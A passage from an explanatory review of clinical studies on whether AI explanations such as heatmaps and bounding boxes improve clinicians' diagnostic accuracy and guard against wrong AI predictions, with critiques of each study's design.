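| Correct | 92.8 | 85.3 |
| Wrong | 23.6 | 26.1 |

When the advice was correct, physicians did significantly better with boxes than with typical examples, and they spent about four seconds less considering it. The largest gain was for a rib fracture, which 64 per cent diagnosed correctly with a box, compared with 46 per cent with a typical example. A fracture is easy to overlook but easy to confirm once somebody points to it. When the advice was wrong, the difference was small and could be due to chance, partly because there were fewer such cases.

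Physicians also accepted advice more readily and quickly when it came with a box, whether the advice was right or wrong. If both differences in the table are real, boxes would still give better results overall unless the system was wrong more than three quarters of the time. But no group in the experiment received advice without an explanation, so we can't tell from it whether boxes are better than no explanation. We also can't learn much from it about ordinary heatmaps, because a radiologist who draws a box around a fracture knows why the box is there.

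*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024) compared AI advice with and without heatmaps for radiologists looking for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Those who saw heatmaps had a balanced accuracy of 83.8 per cent, compared with 79.1 per cent for those who saw only the AI's output. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of diseased images and the share of healthy images that people judge correctly. Both groups detected 90.4 per cent of the disease, so the benefit must have come from fewer false alarms. These figures imply that the heatmap group judged about 77 per cent of healthy images correctly, compared with about 68 per cent for the other group.

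This is the clearest benefit for clinicians among these experiments, perhaps because of the task. A radiologist who suspects a false alarm can look at the highlighted spot and see that there is no lesion. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, clinicians had to infer from highlighted bones that the model was using the patient's age, then decide to discount its prediction.

A medically correct explanation can also do harm. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of textual and visual explanations, found that explanations helped when their correctness matched the AI's. Incorrect explanations made people perform worse when the AI was right, and correct ones misled people into agreeing with the AI when it was wrong. For example, a heatmap might accurately highlight a shadow on the lung that the model has misdiagnosed, which would make the wrong diagnosis more convincing.

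### Studies from 2025 and 2026

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers looked for abnormalities in X-rays of arms and hands. They gave a first opinion, then saw a Grad-CAM map, and later saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. The AI had performed well in laboratory tests, but it was right about only 12 of the study's 21 hospital examinations. The feedback improved accuracy except when the AI was wrong or, among students, when the X-ray showed disease. Participants' trust in the AI fell during the study, but this did not protect them from its errors. Each person saw only three examinations, so they had little chance to learn when the AI failed.

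*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026) reports a much larger benefit. Three radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent with Grad-CAM maps, and their reading time fell by about a quarter. But the radiologists had already read the same scans without the maps, so familiarity could explain both improvements. A fair comparison would have randomised the order or used different scans.

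Some evidence suggests that a heatmap's position can help doctors decide when to trust a prediction. *The Association Between Heatmap Position and the Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested four algorithms on images of bowel polyps and found that all four were more accurate when the heatmap covered more of the polyp. This doesn't show that doctors who see the maps make better decisions. Large, clear polyps might also be easier both to classify and for a heatmap to cover, which could explain the result.

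*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) systematically reviews 51 studies with clinicians. Of the 34 that explicitly measured decisions or diagnostic accuracy, 23 reported a positive effect. However, the median study had only ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated about 60 per cent of the studies as having a high risk of bias. The largest study had 118 participants, so the review can't include either of the randomised experiments with 457 and 220 clinicians.

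The count also mixes the benefit of AI with the benefit of explaining it. One of the positive examples is a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent without AI, 87.7 per cent with its predictions, and 88.5 per cent with both the predictions and SmoothGrad heatmaps. The heatmaps added less than one percentage point, and the difference was not statistically significant.

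Ud Din and colleagues found far less evidence on safety. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two reported an improvement, both with explanations designed to make clinicians question the AI, and two reported harm. In one of the studies that reported harm, clinicians followed 86 per cent of the deliberately wrong predictions.

The review identifies only one study that tested heatmaps during real-time clinical work. In that study, 45 emergency physicians saw a highly accurate model's predictions with Grad-CAM maps but didn't change their diagnoses. The physicians seem to have disregarded the AI's advice altogether, so the result doesn't show that heatmaps are less useful than predictions alone.
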